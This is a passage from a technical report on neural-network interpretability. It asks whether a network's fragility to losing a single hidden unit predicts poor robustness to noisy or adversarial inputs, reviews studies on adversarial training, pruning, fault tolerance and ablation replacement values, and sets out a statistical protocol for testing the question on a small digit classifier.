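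The silencing distance can also be infinite. The constant unit described earlier has incoming weights of zero, so no input can silence it, yet the network gets every A input wrong without it.

In networks that read images, random noise and adversarial changes differ greatly in their power to silence a unit. Suppose a unit reads 784 pixels through weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and has an activation of 4. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the sum reduces it by 3.92, almost to zero. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel each other and typically change the sum by only 0.14. (The calculation ignores the fact that a black pixel cannot get any darker.)

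### Why training might still link the two

Fragility to removal and fragility to changed inputs may still go together in the networks that people train. Those networks are rarely made by splitting a unit by hand, and gradient descent may tend to produce networks that are either robust in both respects or fragile in both. The margin is an obvious common factor. If a correct answer has a small margin, a modest contribution is enough to give a unit a ratio above 1, and a modest change to the input may push the score across the threshold.

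El Mhamdi and colleagues offer a more formal link. Suppose $x_i$ is one of the numbers entering a layer and $y$ is the output. To first order, moving $x_i$ by up to $\delta$ changes $y$ by at most $\delta\,|\partial y/\partial x_i|$, and setting it to zero changes $y$ by $|x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i|$. Both effects depend on the slope $\partial y/\partial x_i$. El Mhamdi and colleagues use this shared dependence to bound the damage an adversary can do by altering one number in terms of the variance of the damage from random failures, and vice versa. They conclude that researchers should study fault tolerance and adversarial robustness together.

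Their proofs treat a failed hidden unit as a failed input to the layers above it. For hidden units, the bounds therefore connect removal with adversarial changes to the hidden activations, which nobody can set directly from outside the network. Splitting a unit into $k$ copies divides the slope with respect to each copy by $k$, which is consistent with the bounds, but it doesn't change the slope with respect to the pixels. The bounds also rely on the assumptions behind their other estimates, and a small network with a critical unit is likely to violate those assumptions.

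Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider changes to pixels and weights at the same time. If every pixel can move by $\epsilon_x$ and every weight in one hidden layer by $\epsilon_w$, their bound on the change in the gap between two scores has the form

$$(\epsilon_w A + \epsilon_x B)\,C.$$

Here $A$ is the total activation entering the altered layer, $B$ is the most by which the network can amplify a pixel change up to the end of that layer, and $C$ is the most by which the later layers can amplify any error. Training that reduces $C$ improves the guarantee against both changed pixels and changed weights, while training that reduces only $B$ improves it just for changed pixels. The theory therefore allows a link between the two kinds of fragility but does not require one.

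### What happens in trained networks

The most direct test would be to train many networks on the same task, measure each one's removal fragility and input robustness, and check whether the two are correlated. None of the studies below does exactly this with single hidden units, but each measures something close to either removal fragility or input robustness.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed selectivity during training, which the earlier ablation studies had not done. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the network's average selectivity index from the usual loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. For each setting, they trained 20 copies of an 18-layer convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They tested the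 networks on images corrupted in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity, and on adversarial images.

Discouraging selectivity raised average accuracy on the spoiled images from 13.5% to 17%, and it helped with all 15 kinds of damage. A shorter account, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), divides accuracy on spoiled images by accuracy on clean ones, to check that the gain did not just come from a better network. Lower selectivity still helped with 12 of the 15. But less selective networks were easier to fool with adversarial images, apparently because their outputs responded more strongly to small changes in the pixels.

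Selectivity and robustness to changed inputs seem to affect each other. Training the networks on adversarial images made their units more selective, while a training method meant to help with corrupted images made them less selective. Selectivity made no difference on a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

Leavitt and Morcos removed no units, and selectivity is a poor proxy for fragility to removal, as the two XOR units illustrate. Their experiment is still informative because changing selectivity moved two kinds of input robustness in opposite directions. Any property that rose or fell steadily with selectivity would therefore accompany more of one kind of robustness and less of the other. Anyone who predicts that a network with critical units will handle changed inputs badly has to specify which changes.

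In *Frivolous Units*, Casper and colleagues trained convolutional networks of the same layout at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size. They then removed random sets of units and counted the test images on which the network's answer stayed the same. Wide networks withstood removals much better than narrow ones under one common way of choosing the starting weights. Under another, which differed only in how widely those weights varied, extra width helped much less, and the wide networks instead developed many units with strongly correlated activations. Accuracy did not fall with width in either case. So ordinary training can produce networks that differ in their tolerance of removal just because their starting weights were chosen differently. The experiment did not test these networks on changed inputs, but networks like these would suit such a test well.

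*Adversarial training*, which mixes adversarial images into the training set, gives the clearest evidence that one kind of robustness can increase while the other decreases. Tsai and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, then attacked the input pixels and the weights together. The adversarially trained network resisted changes to the pixels but was less robust than the standard network to changes in its weights. A network trained to withstand changes to its weights was only slightly better than the standard one against changed pixels. Combining adversarial training with a penalty on sensitivity to the weights improved both kinds of robustness and raised the overall robustness score by about 24% over adversarial training alone.

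Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found a similar trade-off with a disturbance closer to ablation. They trained networks with three convolutional layers on MNIST and set a growing share of the weights to zero at random. The adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy when fewer weights had been zeroed than the ordinary ones did, and the gap was clear once the share passed 20%. The study covers only five runs, and their results varied greatly. Adversarial training also added five epochs (passes through the training images) to the original ten, so the extra training may account for some of the gap. Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training creates a decision boundary that faults easily disturb.

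These results contradict a simple rule that robust networks are robust to everything. They say less about critical units, because changing many weights slightly and removing one unit can rank two networks in opposite orders. The XOR network and its eight-unit split show how. Suppose an attacker may change every outgoing weight by up to $\epsilon$. On (1,1), the change in the output can reach $3\epsilon$ in the original network, where the activations are 2 and 1. In the split network, three units have an activation of 2 and five have an activation of 1, so it can reach $11\epsilon$. With a margin of 0.5, the original tolerates changes of up to about 0.17 per weight and the split version only about 0.045. The version that survives the loss of any unit is almost four times as sensitive to this attack. (The calculation is the present author's own.)

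Other studies report that robustness to weight changes and robustness to input changes improve together. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) compares two classifiers of particle jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. One classifier had a constraint associated with lower curvature of the loss, meaning the loss bent less sharply as the weights changed. When the researchers added random errors to each particle's momentum, the constrained classifier lost less of its accuracy. The paper links lower curvature to robustness to changes in both weights and inputs.

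A network sits in a *flat* region if small changes to its weights barely affect the loss. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) prove that flatness implies robustness to adversarial changes only in the immediate neighbourhood of an input. They also found that adversarial examples further away often lie in large flat regions, where the network is confidently wrong even though its loss is insensitive to small weight changes. Removing a unit is a large change to a few weights, so a measure of flatness may not reflect its effect at all.

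Designers can train a network for both kinds of robustness at once, as Tsai and colleagues did. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a training method that changes the inputs and the weights together at every step, each in the direction that raises the loss. If such methods became common, the two kinds of robustness would tend to appear together because of the training objective. Removal fragility would still not be a reliable sign of input fragility in networks trained some other way.

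### Where losing a unit is the actual risk

Fragility to removal matters most directly when part of the network may fail. On an ordinary computer, the network is software, and a breakdown is more likely to stop the whole machine than to silence one unit. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that *neuromorphic* chips are different. In these chips, the units and connections are physical parts, so one can fail while the rest keep running. Someone who plans to put a small classifier on such a chip has good reason to care whether it has a unit like unit 12.

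Dangarikar and Merkel simulated faults of this kind in software. The table gives their results for adversarially trained networks, with the spread over five runs. "Attacked" refers to adversarial images whose pixels differ from the originals by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weights pruned before the faults | Clean images, no faults | Attacked images, no faults | Clean images, 40% of weights failed |
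|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 91.2% | 70.4% ± 31.1 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 80.9% ± 13.8 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 91.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 89.1% ± 7.0 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% ± 17.0 |

With a spread of 31 points, the same fault rate could do almost no damage in one run and severe damage in another. Dangarikar and Merkel attribute this to which weights happened to fail, as one would expect if some connections matter far more than others. But each run also started from different random weights, and the researchers did not trace the failures to particular units.

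Attackers can also cause faults deliberately. Dangarikar and Merkel cite a 2019 study in which an attacker used Rowhammer, a technique for flipping bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. The attack could reduce a network's accuracy by up to 99%, even if the attacker had no knowledge of the model.

Pruning is the other case in which parts are actually removed. If an engineer deletes whole units and doesn't retrain the network, ablation results apply exactly, including the losses that don't show up in overall accuracy. The results don't carry over directly to retrained networks. In the table, networks that were retrained after losing 80% of their weights were as accurate as the complete ones on clean images and only slightly less accurate on attacked images.

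The fault rate counts only the weights that remain after pruning, so the table doesn't show that pruned networks survive faults equally well, even though the differences at 40% faults follow no clear trend. At that rate, the unpruned network loses 40% of its original weights to faults and the most heavily pruned one loses 8%.

*Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) reports that when researchers removed connections from trained networks without retraining them, which of two training methods gave the more resilient networks depended on the order of removal. Findings on pruning and adversarial robustness are also mixed. Dangarikar and Merkel cite one study in which heavy pruning of individual weights made networks much easier to fool and another in which removing whole structures made them harder to fool.

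*Quantisation*, which stores weights with fewer bits, is a weaker case, because it disturbs every weight and removes a unit only if all its outgoing weights round to zero. Redundancy can even make that more likely. If we round the outgoing weights of the XOR network to whole numbers, the original weights of 1 and −2 survive unchanged. In the eight-unit version, the weights of 1/3 and −2/5 all become zero, and the network answers 0 to everything. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 instead leaves all four answers correct in both versions, so the step size has to suit the weights. (Again, the arithmetic is the present author's.)

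Tsai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network kept its accuracy after quantisation because its designers had accounted for its sensitivity to weight changes. That sensitivity is a better guide to how quantisation will affect a network than the effect of deleting units. *From Arithmetic to Logic* adds that quantised networks remain vulnerable to flipped bits, so a network that passes a quantisation test may still fail on faulty hardware.

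Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, could accidentally disable a critical unit. If it lowered the bias of unit 2 in the XOR network by just over 0.25, the network would get (1,1) wrong. Lowering the bias by 1 would make the unit output zero on all four inputs. Gradient descent on those inputs could not then reactivate the unit, because a ReLU's slope is zero when the unit is inactive.

Identical backup units would offer little protection, because copies with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same updates and change together. But if the new data still includes the old kinds of input, training can repair damage as it occurs, much as the small patch repaired OLMo-1B after it lost a super weight. It is plausible that networks with critical units forget more during fine-tuning, but none of the studies discussed here tested this.

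## How to test whether a critical unit matters for robustness

Suppose a researcher has trained a digit classifier with 20 hidden units, and its users have a scanner that adds grain to every image. Removing unit 12 makes the network misclassify most 4s. The researcher wants to know whether the network will also make unusually many errors on grainy 4s. For a network this small, a few thousand test images and a program that can rerun the network many times are enough to find out.

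### Name the disturbance and the result that would count

The researcher first writes down the disturbance, including its strength, and the result that would count as showing that the unit matters. Here, the criterion might be that, among images with the same margin, grain causes errors at least 5 percentage points more often on images that depend on unit 12. Without a written criterion, the researcher could easily try blur, rotation and low contrast as well, then report whichever gave a difference.

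A more convenient disturbance may not affect a network in the same way as the real one. Guest and colleagues compared the usual ways of damaging a network: cutting connections, removing units, scaling all the weights down, and adding noise to the weights or the activations. In a network that had learned sequences of everyday actions, all of these except scaling had equivalent effects. In their network that names animals and objects, the type of damage affected which items it named less accurately. Random damage also varies between attempts, so they advise applying it many times at each strength and averaging the results.

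### Remove every unit and keep the result for every input

A researcher with 10,000 test images can use 5,000 to explore and reserve the other 5,000 for a final test. On the first half, they record the intact network's margin for every image. They then remove each of the 20 units in turn and record the network's answer and scores for every image, which takes 100,000 runs. The resulting table has a row for each image and a column for each unit, and it shows every vulnerable set.

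Overall accuracy would hide much of this. If accuracy falls by 40 points on a digit that makes up a tenth of the images and doesn't change on the others, overall accuracy falls by only 4 points. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with pruning in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. When they removed 90% of an ImageNet classifier's weights during training, overall accuracy fell from 76.68% to 72.60%, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Those networks could adapt as they lost weights, so the figures don't apply to ablation, but overall accuracy can be just as misleading there.

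One program in candle-mi, a software library for studying networks, removes each unit in turn, and then each pair of units, from the small recurrent networks in *AlgZoo*. It checks each answer but keeps only the average accuracy, so a user who wants vulnerable sets has to change it to save the individual results.

Its test of pairs is worth copying, because removing one unit at a time misses units that compensate for each other. To get an interaction score, the program takes the change in accuracy from removing both units and subtracts the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. If removing either unit lowers accuracy by 5 points and removing both lowers it by 40, the score is −40 − (−10) = −30. A strongly negative score suggests that the units compensate for each other. Twenty units form 190 pairs, so testing them all still takes little computation.

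### Choose the replacement value

The researcher then repeats the sweep with other replacement values, because the value can change which inputs the network fails on, as in the XOR network.

| Replacement | Value given to the unit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The effect of a dead unit |
| Mean | Its average activation over all the inputs | Whether the network needs the unit's activation to vary |
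| Resampled | Its activation on another input, chosen at random | The effect of a normal signal that belongs to the wrong input |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | The least damage that losing the unit's information can do |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into a mean $\mu$ and a variation $\delta(x)$ around it, and notes that zero ablation removes both parts while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. So if zero ablation of a unit harms the network but mean ablation does not, the unit is acting as a bias, like the constant unit described earlier.

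*Optimal ablation* comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They note that a replacement value can do harm in two ways. It deletes what the unit conveyed about the input, and it can also insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. Suppose a unit is strongly active only on 4s. Holding it at a high value on every image deletes the information and also gives the network false evidence that every image is a 4. To measure the deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they choose the constant

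$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact network's output, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the unit held at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better. Resampling uses a different constant each time, so its expected loss is an average of those constants' expected losses, which can't be lower than the lowest of them.

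Different ablation methods can give very different losses. Li and Janson removed attention heads and MLP blocks from GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a task that involves identifying which of two people in a sentence received an object. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their reasoning, all the loss above the optimal-ablation level is spoofing, so most of the loss under zero ablation came from replacing the component's output with zero in particular.

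They find the constant by starting at the mean and using gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, adopted this procedure but checks the loss on separate validation data every 50 steps and stops if it hasn't improved for 150 steps. For a single hidden unit, the constant is one number, so the researcher can instead try a few dozen values across the unit's normal range.

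Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, shows that the mean is the best constant to replace a unit's activation with if the unit feeds the scores directly and the loss is the squared change in the scores. The loss is then the variance of the unit's activation times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Replacing the activation with a constant $c$ is equivalent to deleting the unit and adding $c$ times the outgoing weight to each score's bias, so the ablated network is an ordinary network with one fewer unit.

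Replacing a unit's activation with the constant that changes the scores least may still cause the most errors. In an example constructed for this report, a unit with an outgoing weight of 1 has an activation of 0 on nine inputs, which each have a score of −0.3, and an activation of 5 on a tenth, which has a score of 1. The network gets all ten right. Setting the unit to zero makes only the tenth answer wrong. Holding it at its mean of 0.5 gives a smaller average squared change in the scores, 2.25 instead of 2.5, but it raises the nine negative scores to 0.2 and makes all ten answers wrong. Researchers should therefore count errors as well as measure loss.

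The inputs used to choose the constant also matter. If a unit outputs 1 on every 4 and 0 on every other digit, the best constant for the 4s alone is 1, which leaves every 4 correctly classified and makes the unit look unnecessary for them. Choosing the constant on the full mix of digits avoids this. Even then, optimal ablation can't remove all spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that no constant is neutral when every value of a component conveys something definite. They add that the method may activate mechanisms that the intact model did not use.

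Later work suggests that the choice of replacement value matters most when a researcher replaces much of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) replaced the components that a prediction depended on with zero, mean or resampled values, and the results differed by at most seven points. When it instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling.

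A selective failure is more convincing when it appears under several replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a language model on "off-by-one addition", in which every sum is one too high. Ablating the attention heads responsible for the extra step reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. This happened whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value chosen for each example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for a model and therefore repeats its main experiments with the mean.

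Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and treat every replacement as a point on one scale. They take two matched inputs with different right answers. If a unit has activation $h(x)$ on one and $h(x')$ on the other, holding it at $v$ on the first is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{h(x') - h(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{h(x)+h(x')}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its activations on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the activation it has on the other input. If the unit's activation is 3 on this input and 1 on the other, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past its value on the input with the opposite answer. For this pair, zero ablation is a stronger intervention than swapping the activations, although it sounds like simple removal.

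The researcher can lower the unit's activation in ten steps and note when each answer fails. If the unit feeds the score directly, the answer for an input with a contribution ratio of 4 fails once the unit has lost a quarter of its activation, while the answer for an input with a ratio of 1.1 fails only after the unit has lost over 90%. Both inputs are in the vulnerable set, but small disturbances to the unit threaten only the first.

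The researcher should decide whether to test the vulnerable set found by replacing the unit's signal with zero or with the optimal constant. Zero is the right replacement if the concern is a dead unit. The optimal constant is better for grainy images, because scanner grain changes the unit's signal without switching the unit off. If the unit is active on only one digit in ten, the optimal constant will often be close to zero, and the two sets will be similar.

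### Repeat with other seeds and widths

A researcher can't tell from one network what a training method tends to produce. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for each level of pruning, which is feasible for a small digit classifier too. The researcher might train 30 networks from different random starts at each of four widths (10, 20, 40 and 80 hidden units). Removing each hidden unit in turn from all 120 networks takes 4,500 passes through the images.

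Units with the same number in different networks need not play the same role, so the researcher needs a measure that can be compared across networks. One choice is the largest share of any digit's correct answers that is lost when a single unit is removed. The researcher can then check whether networks with a higher share also make more errors on grainy images. The networks should have the same width, because width can affect both fragility to removal and accuracy on grainy images. Five runs are too few for this comparison. Dangarikar and Merkel warn that their results varied so much between runs that they indicate only the direction of an effect.

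Rescaling a ReLU unit is an easy way to check the code. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change what the network computes, so it should not change the vulnerable sets either. Asiaee used similar rescalings to test ways of choosing which units to keep when pruning. Choosing units by the variance of their activations gave sets that overlapped no more than expected by chance across functionally identical networks. Choosing them by that variance multiplied by the squared outgoing weights gave the same set every time.

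### Compare inputs with the same margin

The researcher then adds grain to the images and compares errors on the vulnerable set with errors on other images. The images compared must have the same margin, because the network misclassifies images with small margins under almost any disturbance, including the removal of a unit.

An unmatched comparison can be misleading. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a unit contributes exactly 1 to the margin of every image. Its vulnerable set is every image with a margin below 1. If grain changes no margin by more than 0.8, all the resulting errors will fall in that set because it contains the images closest to the threshold. This would happen even if the grain never changed the unit's activation.

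Hooker and colleagues found that the images most affected by pruning were already hard to classify. They selected images for which the most common answer from 30 pruned networks differed from that of 30 unpruned ones. An unpruned network classified only 39.81% of a sample of these images correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. People were also more than twice as likely to find the official label wrong or inadequate for these images as for others. Pruned networks were more sensitive to corrupted images, but if an image is misclassified both after pruning and under noise, that alone is not evidence that the missing weights are responsible, because the image may already have been hard.

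To match the groups, the researcher pairs each image in the vulnerable set with one outside it that is also correctly classified and has nearly the same margin. If no such images exist, as in the extreme case above, the comparison is impossible and the researcher should report that.

The margin is an imperfect measure of how much change an input can withstand. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) estimated the smallest pixel change that would alter each answer in networks trained to resist adversarial images. In most of the networks, images with larger margins could withstand larger changes, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, but in two the relationship was much weaker. These results may not apply to ordinary networks or to scanner grain, so the researcher should check how well margins predict errors on grainy images in their own network. If margins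 predict those errors poorly, matching on margin controls for little.

If removing unit 12 breaks nearly every 4, almost no 4s are left to use as controls, so the controls will be mostly other digits. Grain may be worse for 4s than for those digits for reasons unrelated to unit 12. The researcher can get around this by testing the same 4s in networks that were trained from other random starts and don't rely on any single unit to classify them. Margins have different scales in different networks, so the researcher should first divide each margin by the median margin in its network.

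### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. In the first half of the test images, 400 depend on unit 12. With grain added, the network misreads 72 of them, or 18%. It misreads 48 of the 400 matched controls, or 12%. The difference is 6 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{400} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400}} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a $z$ of about 2.4. If the true error rates were equal, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.7% of the time. That would pass the usual 5% test, which requires a $z$ of about 2.0.

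But the researcher made the same comparison for all 20 units and picked unit 12 because its difference was the largest. If the comparisons were independent and none of the differences were real, at least one would still pass the 5% test 64% of the time. A *Bonferroni correction* allows for this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each unit must then pass a 0.25% test, which requires a $z$ of about 3.0, so unit 12 fails.

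This doesn't show that unit 12 is irrelevant. With the correction, the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 points fewer errors on the vulnerable set to 13.6 points more. The researcher set out to detect a difference of 5 points, but the experiment was too small for that after a search through 20 units.

The researcher would not have needed the correction if they had chosen the unit without looking at the grainy images, for example by taking the one with the largest vulnerable set. With many units, a researcher can use a less strict method and control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported effects that are false. Ahmad and colleagues held this rate at 5% across all the components they tested in each model. They also froze their fitted lines before checking them on doses they had not used for fitting.

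The researcher then uses the held-out second half of the images, keeping unit 12, the strength of the grain and the matching rule the same. They remove the unit again to find the new vulnerable set and make a single comparison, now with a cutoff of $z = 2.0$. Merging the two halves would defeat the purpose of holding one out, because the researcher chose unit 12 based on the first half.

If the second half also provides 400 images in each group and the true difference is 6 points, the test has only about a two-in-three chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 550 images in each group. The largest of 20 observed differences tends to overstate the true one, so the true difference may be smaller. Detecting a difference of 4 points with the same 80% chance would take about 1,200 images in each group.

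Researchers can gain some precision without new images by applying, say, 50 random patterns of grain to each image and using the share of patterns that cause an error. They should still count each image as one observation, because 50 versions of the same badly written 4 are not independent tests.

### Split the unit, then retrain with dropout

If the difference also appears in the second half, the images that depend on unit 12 are more sensitive to grain than their margins would predict, but the unit may not be the cause. The researcher can test this by running the network on each grainy image while holding unit 12 at the activation it had on the clean version. If this removes most of the errors, and restoring other units removes fewer, the grain causes most of the errors by changing unit 12's activation. If the errors remain, these images are sensitive to grain for some other reason.

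The other possibility is that the trouble comes from relying on a single unit. To test this, the researcher splits the unit into $k$ equal copies, as in the XOR network, with $k$ larger than the highest contribution ratio. Removing any one copy should then not break the network. Its errors on grainy images should stay the same as before the split, apart from tiny rounding differences, and any larger change means there is a mistake in the code.

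Splitting should also help against independent weight noise if the noise is proportional to the size of each weight. The copies' errors partly cancel, so $k$ copies reduce the typical error in the score by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, and four copies halve it. But if the noise in every outgoing weight has the same absolute size, four copies double the typical error from those weights. The researcher therefore needs to know which kind of noise the hardware produces.

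Retraining with dropout is a separate experiment, because it changes what the network computes as well as how it spreads the computation across its units. The researcher trains pairs of networks, one with dropout and one without, giving both networks in a pair the same random initial weights. The researcher then measures the damage from removing units and the errors on grainy images in each network.

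Li and Janson point out that dropout makes zero ablation harder to interpret. Dropout trains the later layers to treat a zero as a missing signal, so zero ablation causes less spoofing, but dropout also encourages redundancy. Either effect could make the loss after zero ablation smaller. If the loss under the optimal constant is also smaller, the network has probably become more redundant.

The evidence on whether dropout improves input robustness is mixed. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) reports that image classifiers trained with dropout resisted adversarial images about as well as ordinary ones. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) found a clear benefit on MNIST when dropout followed every non-linear layer and the training set included adversarial images made with a one-step method. Robustness peaked at a dropout rate of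 0.4. Dropout helped there by reducing overfitting to the adversarial images, so an increase in input robustness doesn't necessarily come from redundancy.

The researcher should measure fault tolerance and robustness directly. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) concluded that adversarial training harms fault tolerance because it widened the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap is only indirect evidence of what happens when a unit fails.

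### What each outcome supports

| Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No single or paired removal breaks most of a recognisable group | The network has no critical unit or pair for the groups and replacement values tested |
| A unit is critical at zero but harmless at its mean | The network needs the unit's usual level, as it would need a bias |
| Vulnerable images fail more often under noise, but no more than controls with the same margin | Small margins account for the failures |
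| Vulnerable images fail more often than matched controls on fresh data, and restoring the unit corrects most of the errors | The noise does its harm through this unit |
| The same difference appears, but restoring the unit doesn't help | These images are sensitive to noise for another reason |
| Splitting protects against unit loss and leaves errors on noisy images unchanged | Splitting is worthwhile if units may fail, but not as protection against noisy images |
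| Dropout reduces both removal damage and errors on noisy images | This training method improves both, though one improvement need not cause the other |
| Dropout reduces only removal damage | On this task, a network can become less fragile to removal without handling noisy images better |

Much of this becomes impractical in large networks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. There are 190 pairs for 20 units, about 840,000 for the LSTM with 1,300 units, and about 600 million billion for a language model with 1.1 billion units.

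Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, offer a shortcut for researchers who already suspect that particular components matter. They remove the suspected components, then remove each remaining component in turn, and look for those that matter much more than they did in the intact model. This takes two removals for each candidate instead of one for every pair. For unit 12 in the small network, a researcher would remove each of the other 19 units once with unit 12 present and once with it absent.

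Gong and colleagues tested the method on three attention heads in GPT-2-small that help the model pick the right name from a sentence. Removing all three lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. The method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless component until something else fails, so removing components one at a time, however carefully, is not guaranteed to find it.

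Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such components are usually dormant. In four language models that judged statements true or false, most of the components that seemed to compensate had already been opposing the main signal, and their opposition shrank in proportion when that signal was weakened. The strength of this effect correlated with how closely the two components' weights aligned, so a search for candidates could start with the weights. Both methods still need a known starting point, and neither searches a whole model for critical units.

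Testing a random sample of units can at least put an upper limit on how common critical units are. If a researcher tests 1,000 randomly chosen units and none is critical, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all units are critical. In a model with a million units, there could still be almost 3,000 critical ones.
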